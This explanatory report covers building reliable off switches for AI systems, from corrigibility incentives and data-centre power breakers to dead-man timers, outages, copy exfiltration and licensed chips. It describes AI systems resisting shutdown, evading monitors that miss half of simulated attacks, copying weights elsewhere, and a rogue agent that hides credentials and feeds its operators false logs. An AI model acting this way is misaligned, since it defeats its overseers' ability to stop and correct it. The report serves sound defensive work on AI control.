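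Separation can also weaken the incentive to interfere. The original game does not cover this because bypassing the human always works there. In the first example, where the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 2 and bypassing the human is worth 4. If an attempt to bypass the human instead succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt leads to shutdown, worth 0, then the attempt is worth 4q. The robot therefore does better to wait if q is below one half.

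This deterrent disappears when the robot expects the human to switch it off anyway. Waiting is then worth 0, so even a 1% chance of success makes it worthwhile to resist. The switch therefore has to withstand interference when someone is about to use it. Training also has to make the system accept shutdown even when resisting might work.

Conitzer explores a more unusual combination of the two approaches, in which shutdown is the AI's main goal. The developer would put the system inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what it can reach, with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox would be just weak enough that a system with any dangerous ability could break out and switch itself off. A less capable system would be unable to get out, so it would work on its second goal, the task people want done.

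Conitzer acknowledges that the system might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or make large changes in the world first to be sure of succeeding. Developers would also have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and after each shutdown they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among several, and it would still need a working switch.

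Training makes a system less inclined to interfere with shutdown, and keeping the switch outside its software makes it less able to, so neither can replace the other. But both may well fail together, because a more capable model could be better both at appearing to accept shutdown and at finding a way around the switch. Developers should therefore test them separately. They can check whether a model accepts shutdown when it could easily resist, and whether the switch still works when the system's software is set to ignore every order.

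## What would a shutdown channel outside the AI's own software consist of?

An operator who knows which building an AI system runs in can stop it by cutting its power or its network connection. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", because it amounts to unplugging a cable. The harder job is building one that still works when other things at the site have failed, and that doesn't do so much damage that nobody dares to use it. (Copies of the system in other buildings are a separate problem.)

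### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI kill switches by "intervention level", ranging from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an owner with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, and that owner may not be the company that developed the AI. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and whoever controls the power can disconnect one chip or the whole data centre.

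Inside a single data centre, a stop can act in six main places. The speeds below are rough estimates for a well-run site.

| Where the stop acts | Who operates it | What it stops | What it shares with the AI system | Speed | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | The company using the agent | The agent's use of tools and accounts | Login services, often some servers | Seconds, or longer if old credentials stay valid until they expire | Other programs with the same credentials |
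| Serving software | The company running the model | New output from the model | Servers, operating system, network | Seconds | Every user of that model |
| Control plane | The cloud or data-centre operator | Programs on any or all servers | Network, administrator accounts, sometimes servers | Seconds to minutes | Other work under the same control plane |
| Out-of-band server management | The data-centre operator | Individual servers | Server hardware, power supply, often the network | Seconds if forced, minutes if orderly | Unsaved work on those servers |
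| Network disconnection | The network team | Contact with the outside, or between servers | Cables and switches | About a second by remote control, minutes by hand | Other traffic, including remote repair |
| Power distribution | The building's electrical staff | Everything on the circuit | The building and its wiring | Under a second | Unsaved data and any other equipment on the circuit |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. The program around the model is conventional software, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), so revoking its credentials stops it from using an account whatever the model writes. This is the narrowest kind of stop, because an operator can revoke an agent's access to the payroll system and leave the rest of its work alone. But the model keeps running, and anything the agent has already ordered may still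 arrive.

The serving software loads the weights and passes users' requests to the model. Switching off this software stops the model for everyone, while cutting off only some users requires preparation. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

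The control plane can stop programs across thousands of servers with one command, so it is the obvious tool for an ordinary shutdown. But it is also one of the components most likely to be broken when a whole cluster goes wrong.

Many servers also contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which can switch the main machine off even after the operating system has crashed. Engineers call this out-of-band management, meaning that it should use a separate network and separate equipment. But Vertiv's *When BMC fails* warns that these controllers share hardware, a power supply and often a network with the servers they manage. Vertiv sells data-centre equipment and has an interest in pointing this out. For a shutdown, the shared power supply matters much less than the shared network, because a power failure that disables the controller usually stops the server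 too, while a network failure can cut off the controller and leave the server running.

Disconnecting an AI system from the external network prevents it from sending emails or using outside services, but the model can keep computing. Disconnecting the servers from one another can stop a large model's computation too, because it needs many chips exchanging data continuously. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on these connections and kill switches for chips among its controls for data centres.

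A shutdown channel that cuts the power shares the fewest parts with the AI's system, and much of the equipment already exists. The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, includes a control for emergency power shutoff. It requires the operator to put the switches where authorised staff can reach them and to protect them from anyone else. According to myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces the controls, the version for cloud services sold to federal agencies requires labelled, covered switches near more than one exit.

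The switch has to sit between the backup batteries and the servers. NIST's *Emergency Power* explains that an uninterruptible power supply takes over almost instantly when the mains fail, so opening the mains switch alone leaves the servers running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

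ManualsLib's *Define E-Stop Requirements*, an older computer-room manual, describes a typical arrangement in which an emergency button and a thermostat both connect to a shunt trip, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it receives an electrical signal. Electrical codes commonly require the button to cut the airflow as well as the power. Designers intended this arrangement for overheating and other emergencies in the room, but the breaker works the same way whatever the reason for opening it. Many data centres probably already have most of a hardware shutdown channel, though perhaps nobody has planned to use it on an AI.

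### What today's tools still depend on

Most products now called AI kill switches act near the top of the table. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks credentials to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes such tools as a separate control plane outside the model's "reasoning loop", so that the agent cannot simply ignore them.

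A credential blocker is a real improvement on typing "stop" to the agent. But it is only outside the model's reasoning, which is weaker protection than being outside everything the AI can read, change or crash. It still needs the login services, the network and its own servers to work. If the fault that made the agent misbehave has also taken down the login service, the operator may have no way to send the block. TechTarget also warns that these tools can interrupt legitimate work.

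OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after agents under test broke out of their restricted environment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

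The 30-minute rule is sensible because doubt leads to a pause rather than further discussion. The monitoring is less independent because it relies on text written by the model being monitored, much as a range safety officer might rely on position data from the rocket's own guidance system. The pause presumably goes through the company's ordinary server software.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, it missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. An operator with a perfect power switch would have had no alarm to act on for the attacks that were always missed. A shutdown channel therefore needs some signals that don't come from the model, such as network traffic measured at the edge of the building or electricity use measured at the breaker.

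### Two outages that hampered their own repair

OpenAI and Meta have both had ordinary faults that disabled the tools for fixing them. Neither outage involved an AI system that resisted anything.

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI introduced a service for collecting measurements from its server clusters, which ran on Kubernetes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service caused every server to make resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem, but the requests overwhelmed the control plane on the largest clusters.

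Engineers received alerts at 3:13 pm and identified the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they identified the cause, and the last at 7:38. They regained access partly by working from outside the control plane, blocking network traffic to it to reduce its load.

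If the engineers had been trying to stop a dangerous model rather than remove a measuring tool, they would have faced the same obstacle, and the model might well have kept running. Kubernetes is designed so that running programs can continue largely without the control plane. OpenAI's services failed mainly because they needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, and stored copies of those addresses kept them working for about 20 minutes.

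OpenAI planned two repairs that affect a shutdown in opposite ways. One was emergency access to the control plane under any load, which would make an order to stop more likely to get through. The other was to let running programs survive longer without the control plane. That is good for customers, but it also means a model would keep running longer after its operators had lost their usual means of stopping it. In another outage, an unresponsive control plane also made it harder for OpenAI to move work off the affected clusters.

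Meta's outage on October 4, 2021 shows that an out-of-band path can also fail. Facebook (2021), as the company was then called, explained that a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network linking its data centres disconnected them all. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. In Communications of the ACM, the security specialist Johnny Young called it alarming that one such tool could be a single point of failure.

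Facebook's engineers then found that both their normal and out-of-band network access were down. Many internal repair tools had also stopped because they depended on the company's DNS, which turns names into network addresses. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and make changes. The outage lasted about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*).

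Facebook doesn't say why the out-of-band access failed, so we can't tell which part the two paths shared. The failure does show that an out-of-band path needs to be tested with the main network switched off. Facebook thought strict building security was worth the slower recovery, and that may be right for an outage. A shutdown switch also needs protection from intruders, but the people allowed to use it shouldn't have to get past the same barriers in an emergency. The simplest solution is to put the switch in a room where they already work.

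Stopping a system is easier than repairing it in one respect, because someone opening a breaker only has to find the right one, while Facebook's engineers had to diagnose the fault and restart the network in working order.

### Pausing, saving and cutting power

A paused model produces no new output but stays in the servers' memory, so the operator can resume it within seconds. Pausing suits an alarm that may be false, but it leaves the operator relying on the serving software to keep the model paused.

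Saving state means writing the contents of memory, including a record of unfinished work, to storage before switching off. This can take minutes, and the AI system's own servers do the writing, so a faulty system may save nothing or something useless. If the save succeeds, the operator can resume from the same point, and investigators have more to examine.

Cutting power does not depend on the software. It erases anything held only in memory, and Perez notes that it may destroy or corrupt the logs that would explain what happened. Operators can reduce the loss of logs by continuously sending them to separate storage that the AI system cannot alter. No shutdown method reverses what the system has already done elsewhere, such as payments made or messages sent.

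An operator who destroys a rocket by mistake cannot get it back, but one who cuts an AI's power by mistake can usually restart the same model that day, since the weights are still in storage. An AI shutdown channel can therefore act on weaker evidence than a rocket's termination system, and its operators can practise with the real equipment.

Restarting has its own risks, though. Facebook's data centres had each reported drops of tens of megawatts in power use, and the company feared that bringing everything back at once could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that suddenly losing a data centre's demand may raise the grid's frequency and local voltage, and that rapid reconnection can lower both. Restarting the model also brings back whatever was wrong with it. Because control planes restart missing programs automatically, a stop has to stay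 in force until a person cancels it.

Some work has to continue after a shutdown. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of driving, which another system has to take over. Turning everything off may be safe for a cluster that trains models, but a cluster that guides vehicles needs a working replacement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown plan must identify in advance which functions have to continue by independent means. Otherwise the operator has to work that out during the emergency, which will probably delay the shutdown.

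### When permission stops arriving

A dead-man timer stops a system unless someone renews its permission to continue. Unlike a button, it can work when the people responsible for stopping the system are unreachable or don't know that anything is wrong. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an essay on an online forum, suggests running a cluster's power through a switch with a mechanical timer that a human operator must reset. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a version in which each chip in a data centre stops unless it receives a message every minute.

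Permission can fail to arrive even when nobody intends a shutdown. Suppose a cluster has 32,000 chips and each message has a one in 100,000 chance of getting lost. The chips need about 46 million messages a day, so lost messages would cause about 460 unintended stops a day. A large training run may halt when even one of its chips does. If a chip stopped only after missing five messages in a row, random losses would almost never stop it, but a six-hour network failure like Facebook's would still stop every chip.

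A longer timer lets the system keep running through longer network failures, but it also gives a misbehaving system more time. With an eight-hour timer, an AI that goes wrong just after a renewal could run for almost eight hours before the timer stopped it, so the timer can back up a shutdown button but not replace it.

Designers also have to choose what the system should do when it loses the signal. Facebook's DNS servers were programmed to withdraw themselves from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, since that normally meant a bad local connection. This rule works well when one location loses contact, because users are sent to another. During Facebook's outage, every location lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew and became unreachable even though they still worked. Rocket Lab lost a healthy Electron rocket in 2017 because of a similar rule.

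The same choice exists in the wiring of a circuit breaker. A shunt trip opens the breaker when it receives a current, so if its control wire breaks, the servers keep running and the shutdown button no longer works. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when it loses its current, so a broken wire stops the servers. This is expensive, but the operator learns that the wire is broken.

For a training cluster, stopping is usually the better response to a lost signal because the main loss is time. If patients or vehicles depend on the system, an abrupt stop may do more harm than a short period without supervision. An operator can also set the equipment to respond in stages. When permission lapses, it could close the external network first, save the servers' work and switch them off after an hour, and cut the power if they are still running ten minutes later. A harmless lapse that someone notices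 quickly would then cause only a short disconnection.

Whoever renews the permission must be outside the AI system, because a program running on the cluster might keep renewing it after everything else had gone wrong. But a person may renew it out of habit. One commenter on the forum essay also worried that a person who controls the timer could use it to threaten an AI that has an interest in staying on. Requiring a second person to know about every renewal and lapse would help with both problems.

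### A design for 4,000 servers

Suppose a company has 4,000 AI servers in one building, arranged in 20 blocks of 200. Each server uses 10 kilowatts, for a total of 40 megawatts. Each server needs only one power feed but has two in case one fails, so every block has two breakers between the backup batteries and the servers. The building has 40 of these breakers.

The company installs two shutdown channels. One, the orderly channel, starts from a small computer in a separate room, with its own battery, its own administrator accounts and a management network that carries no other traffic. When the computer receives an order to stop, it closes the external network links within about a second. It then waits ten minutes for the servers to save their state and signals all 4,000 management controllers to switch the servers off. The operator can skip the ten-minute wait.

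The hardwired channel has no computer. A covered button in a staffed control room and another near an exit connect by wire to the 40 breakers, which have undervoltage releases. Simple delay relays open one block per second, so the site sheds 2 megawatts at a time and is off in 20 seconds. The breakers stay open until someone resets them by hand, and the control plane can't restart programs on servers without power. The dead-man timer triggers the orderly channel first and then the breakers.

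Suppose that each management controller has a one in 1,000 chance of not responding. The orderly channel will then leave about four servers running on average, and the chance that all 4,000 switch off is

0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. A channel that has to succeed thousands of times over will nearly always miss something, even with good parts.

If each breaker also sticks one time in 1,000, all 40 will open about 96% of the time. When one sticks, it leaves a whole block of 200 servers running. Using both channels is much better than using either one. A server keeps running only if its controller fails and at least one of its two breakers sticks, so the average number left on is

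4,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.008

and fewer than one shutdown in 100 would leave any server running. This holds only if the failures are unrelated, so the company also has to list what the channels share.

| Shared part | How it could disable both channels | What the company does about it |
|---|---|---|
| The people who give the order | Nobody is available or willing to act | Lets staff in either of two rooms use either channel, and adds the timer |
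| The alarm | Nobody learns that a stop is needed | Adds network and power readings taken outside the servers |
| Records of what is installed | New servers are connected to neither channel | Tests both channels after every installation |
| The building | A fire or flood damages both sets of cables | Runs the cables along separate routes |
| Maintenance | The same technician makes the same mistake twice | Gives each channel to a different team |
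| The servers' power supply | A management controller loses power | Accepts this, because the server loses power too |

A shutdown channel also depends on accurate records, which are easy to overlook. If a contractor installs an extra block of 200 servers on a circuit without an emergency breaker and nobody adds the block to the list of controllers, those servers will stay on even though both channels appear to work. A power meter would reveal this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring power draw to check that chips are not in use, and Feldgoise and colleagues ask anyone planning a shutdown how they will verify that it worked.

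The meter's location determines how small a load it can detect. If a meter can be wrong by 0.5% of full load, one on the main supply could be off by 200 kilowatts, which is enough to hide 20 servers, though it would easily show a forgotten block using 2 megawatts. A meter on each block could be off by only 10 kilowatts, which is the power used by one server.

The company should also keep door locks, telephones, log storage and the management network on circuits that the emergency buttons do not cut. Other customers' computers should be elsewhere if possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that unplugging a whole data centre would harm any important work that shared the site.

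Suppose a server's time is worth $20 an hour and the cluster saves its state hourly. Cutting the power without warning would lose half an hour of work on average, worth $40,000. If the cluster then took four hours to restart, the idle time would cost another $320,000. Shortening the restart would therefore make operators more willing to cut the power than saving state more often would. These prices are invented, but the total loss is likely to be small compared with the value of a rocket and its satellite.

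### How many drills are enough?

The company can open and close its breakers repeatedly and count the failures, which a range cannot do with its explosives. By the same calculation as for termination systems, the company needs 59 drills without a failure for 95% confidence in a reliability of at least 0.95, and 299 for 0.99. If one drill fails, these totals rise to 93 and 473. At one drill a week, 59 drills would take a little over a year and 299 almost six years. Showing the ranges' figure of 0.999 would take 2,995 drills without a failure, or more than 57 years.

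At $320,000 of idle time per drill, 59 drills would cost about $19 million, so the company might prefer to test one block at a time. This spreads out the disruption, but a reliability of 0.95 for each block does not mean 0.95 for the whole cluster. If the blocks fail independently, all 20 will stop together only about 36% of the time. To support a claim of 0.95 for the cluster, the company would need 1,169 successful single-block drills, which is almost as many block shutdowns as in 59 drills of the whole cluster. It could still save money by holding the drills when servers have to stop for maintenance anyway.

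The count applies only to the equipment and conditions the company tested. An update to the management software could introduce a new fault, so earlier drills of the orderly channel would be weak evidence about the current version. Breakers and wires change far less often, and replacing the AI model does not affect them. A hardwired channel is therefore worth having even if the software one performs better in every drill.

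Some of the AI company's shutdown drills should take place with the control plane switched off, the main network disconnected and the usual operator away, because a real emergency may involve all of these. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had long run "storm" exercises in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook credited these exercises with its smooth restart after the outage, but it had never simulated losing the entire network between its data centres.

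## Can such a channel stop an AI system that runs in more than one place?

A rocket is a single object, and the range tracks its position from liftoff. An AI model can be copied by anyone with access to its weights, and the copy will run on any machine with enough suitable chips. An operator could cut the power to a whole building, confirm on the meter that it is off, and still leave the same model running in another country. No equipment inside the building can fix this, so it is a more serious objection to the rocket comparison than any doubt about breakers or batteries.

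A company that stops 99 out of 100 copies may also achieve very little, because the last copy can be used to replace the others.

How much a shutdown channel can do depends on who holds the copies and whether anyone knows about them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What a shutdown channel can do |
|---|---|---|
| One known site | The site's operator | Stop the model completely, if no copy has left |
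| Several known sites | One company, or a few cloud providers | Stop the model if every site acts, preferably at once |
| Licensed copies at other firms | Each firm that holds a copy | Stop the copies whose holders have a channel and agree to use it |
| Openly published weights | Each person or firm running a copy | Stop particular copies, but never withdraw the model |
| Copies nobody knows about | Nobody, until someone finds them | Nothing |

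Suppose a company runs a model at several sites, each site has a 99% chance of stopping in time, and failures at different sites are unrelated. The chance that all sites stop in time is about 90% with 10 sites and 74% with 30. The sites should also stop at the same time, because a site that is about to shut down could send files to one that is still running. A single command centre makes this easier, but then every site depends on it.

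Copies run by other organizations may be out of the developer's reach. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate its model Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also said it could not see the deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon can presumably still switch off its own servers, but ordering Anthropic to stop those copies would achieve nothing.

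A model is even harder to stop once its weights are published, because the developer cannot recall them. A company that runs such a model can fit a shutdown channel to its own servers, which is worth doing in case its agent goes wrong, but the channel will not stop copies that others run.

Unknown copies have to be found before they can be stopped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options governments might try against a system that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The first two would badly hurt people who depend on electronics and communications, so their inclusion suggests that there are few good alternatives.

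### How quickly can a copy get away?

People say that an AI "copied itself" when they may mean either of two quite different things. The program around the model, together with the agent's notes, might take up only a few megabytes, so an agent with stolen passwords could start a copy of it on another machine in seconds. If the relocated program still sends its requests to the model at the original site, though, stopping the model there stops the agent everywhere. (The program could switch to another company's model. It would then continue from the same notes with different abilities, and perhaps different aims.)

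An agent that also takes the weights no longer needs the original site. This is slower. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the site can send 10 gigabits a second. The transfer takes

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The destination also needs enough specialised chips to hold a terabyte of weights in memory, which rules out ordinary laptops but not a few rented servers.

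Whether copies then multiply or die out depends on how fast people find them. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every 12 hours on average, and people take 24 hours on average to find and stop each copy. Each copy leaves two successors, and the number grows. If setting up a copy took 48 hours instead, each would leave only half a successor on average. Starting from one, the expected total would be

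1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2

copies before the last one stopped. A faster off switch does little to change the outcome here, because most of the 24 hours probably goes on finding the copy. Cutting the last step from an hour to 20 seconds saves about 4% of the time. Making copying slower, or detection faster, matters much more.

### Six steps for stopping an AI

In a Brown University paper dated October 28, 2026, Colgan and colleagues asked what American authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They arranged the possible responses in steps, with cutting off electricity last because it is the most costly and least precise.

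| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
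| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre | Officials must reach many private firms with doubtful legal powers, and may miss a connection |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

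The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Their main scenario is deliberately modest, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. The developer's licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access. It extracts payments disguised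 as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

The agent runs on hardware that people can identify and a technician could turn off, so this case is far less extreme than a superintelligence spreading across the internet. The difficulty is getting someone with access to shut the hardware down.

Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the earlier steps might all fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order the shutdown, which would be a common-cause failure with the AI as the cause.

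A ladder may also lead people to try one step at a time. If officials spend two hours on each of the first five steps without success, they won't cut the power for ten hours, and a 13-minute file transfer would finish long before then. Closing the outside network links at the first serious alarm would be better. That keeps the weights in place, if they haven't already been copied elsewhere, and officials can reopen the links if the alarm is false.

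### What officials could lawfully do

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually obtain a court order, but the system could copy itself in the meantime.

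The paper covers only American domestic authority, and it doesn't find that a data centre's own operator would break the law by opening a breaker. The legal problem arises when private firms will not act. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are then the realistic route, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current policy proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to carry out that decision.

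Their analysis applies only to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they say some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If a system can relocate faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work. That leaves an intermediate range of cases, in which the system is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown but cannot yet escape before someone carries it out. Nobody knows how wide that range is, and better agents will presumably narrow it.

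Utilities sometimes take data centres off the grid for other reasons. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that in 2026 the utility Entergy warned Amazon it would have to start taking its Mississippi data centres off the grid at times of peak demand, and that Amazon rewired them in response. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order in October allowed an electricity distributor to direct large customers to their backup power. These measures are meant to leave enough electricity for everyone else. A data centre can comply fully while it keeps computing on its own generators, so the measures would not stop a rogue AI running there.

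### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

Northern Virginia, where data centres are heavily concentrated, has had at least three events like the two Colgan and colleagues mention, in which backup power kept data centres running. PJM, the region's grid operator, puts the first two, on July 10, 2024 and February 17, 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts each. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, counted about 70 data centres in the first and 40 in the second.

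The third was the largest PJM had ever seen. At 7:56 on the morning of July 22, 2026, a wire pulled loose on a high-voltage line, and protective equipment took the line out of service as intended. Data centres switched to backup power in response to the disturbance, and demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. According to an engineer writing in Power Magazine, the computers in a data centre do not drop a single transaction when it makes this switch.

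So a utility that opened its own switch would probably stop nothing at first. The American Public Power Association notes that no utility equipment disconnected the data centres in July 2024. Their own controls did so, in response to a series of faults that each lasted less than a tenth of a second. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says in its *Incident Review* that it learned from the owners that they had moved to backup systems. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the customers in that event returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Neither event shows how long a site could keep running in a government shutdown, when the utility would refuse to reconnect it. If the site had fuel for 48 hours, the authorities would have to wait two days and also stop fuel deliveries.

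An abrupt power cut at one site can also affect others. In July 2026, the first group of data centres to disconnect from the grid removed almost 3,000 megawatts of demand, which raised the grid's voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another group using about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. A utility that suddenly disconnected one large site could cause neighbouring sites to switch to their generators too.

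This strengthens the case for a switch between the batteries and the servers. In the Brown scenario, such a switch would also let the data centre cut power to the leased racks without affecting other customers, if each customer's equipment had its own circuits.

### Chips that need permission to run

A shutdown switch in one building can't stop a copy of the system running in another. Some researchers therefore propose building the control into the chips, so that it is present wherever the chips are used.

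*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes such a design, with a protected security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's basic software was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically by issuing a digital key. If the licence lapsed, the module would stop the chip from working.

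CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, for example disabling illegally obtained chips. Using licences to stop a rogue AI is harder, because a licence belongs to the chip and the module doesn't necessarily identify which model is running. If an agent rents servers from an honest cloud company that doesn't know what the servers are running, the company will keep renewing the licences and the agent will keep running. Licences work better against chips that are stolen, smuggled or held by someone who refuses to cooperate. Authorities could stop such a chip without finding it by no longer renewing its licence. With weekly renewals, it would stop within seven days.

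Much of the technology already exists. Phones use similar modules to block unauthorised software, and some commercial hardware needs a licence to operate. But makers do not usually design these modules to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. It suggested first making chips "tamper-evident", so that inspectors could see whether anyone had interfered with them, and then working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against attackers as capable as governments as an open problem.

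In September 2026, Axios was still describing the licensed chip as a proposal. The US government does issue licences for AI chips, but they cover export. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) describes case-by-case reviews of sales of certain advanced chips to China and Macau. Such a licence lets a seller ship the chip but doesn't affect whether the chip runs afterwards. If chipmakers had begun the hardening work on the day Axios's article appeared, they would finish between early 2028 and late 2030, by CNAS's estimate.

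By then there would be many older chips without the module. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips needed a licence, the old chips would make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. They could still run a rogue copy until they wore out, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, and a copy needs only a few servers.

Countries would also have to cooperate. CNAS thought this feasible because a small group of allies controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan in key positions. Chips from any country that stayed out would need no licence, and customers who disliked an American off switch might prefer them even if they performed worse. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, discusses the draft Chip Security Act, a US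 bill that involves verifying where chips are, and similarly warns that badly calibrated controls could erode foreign trust in American technology. It adds that the draft did not settle what happens if users fake the signals their chips send.

### Who else could use the switch?

An attacker who gained control of a licensing system could shut down chips all over the world, including those that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, whereas an emergency button shuts down only one building. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* mentions that hackers would find such a system a tempting target and that repressive governments could use it against projects they dislike. An attacker could also forge renewals, so that a dangerous system kept running after everyone thought they had stopped it.

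The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how customers feel about a developer keeping a shutdown switch. Anthropic was contesting a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage, and it did so partly by arguing that it had no such switch. Keeping one would make a developer's system safer in one respect but much harder to sell to an army.

CNAS argued that its design needed no secret monitoring or back door. In a later paper (2024), CNAS accepted that hardware controls can take undesirable as well as desirable forms, and cited Apple's security module, which protects the device's owner, as a good example. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because owners generally want a module that stops thieves from using their phones but may not want one that lets a foreign regulator stop their data centre.

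One remedy is to divide the power to renew. Suppose five organisations in different countries each hold a key, and a chip needs renewals from any three. No single government can then shut the chip down by refusing, and a thief has to steal three keys to forge a renewal. But stopping a dangerous system also takes refusals from at least three of the five, and they could take a week to agree. If the chip needed four renewals instead, any two organisations could stop it, which would help in an emergency but would also let two organisations acting in bad faith shut it down.

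Launch ranges generally accept a higher risk of destroying a good rocket to reduce the risk of failing to destroy a bad one. That is reasonable when a mistake destroys one rocket and its satellite, but much less obviously right for a switch that could stop a large part of the world's computing at once. So the more chips a switch can reach, the more people should have to agree before anyone uses it.

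### What has to be ready before an emergency

Officials and companies can't work out where a model is running while it is trying to escape, so they need an inventory of its copies in advance. The inventory should list each copy's location, its operator, and a phone number that someone answers at any hour. A developer can compile this fairly easily for its own sites, and it can require licensees by contract to report their copies.

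Governments are starting to build part of such a list for a different purpose. Wharton reports that NERC has drafted rules requiring the owners and operators of large computing sites to register, because sites that suddenly disconnect disturb the grid. The threshold is 50 megawatts, so the 4,000-server cluster in the earlier example, which would draw 40 megawatts, would not have to register, although it could run many copies of a large model. The register would include the sites that train the biggest models but omit most of the places where a copy could run unnoticed.

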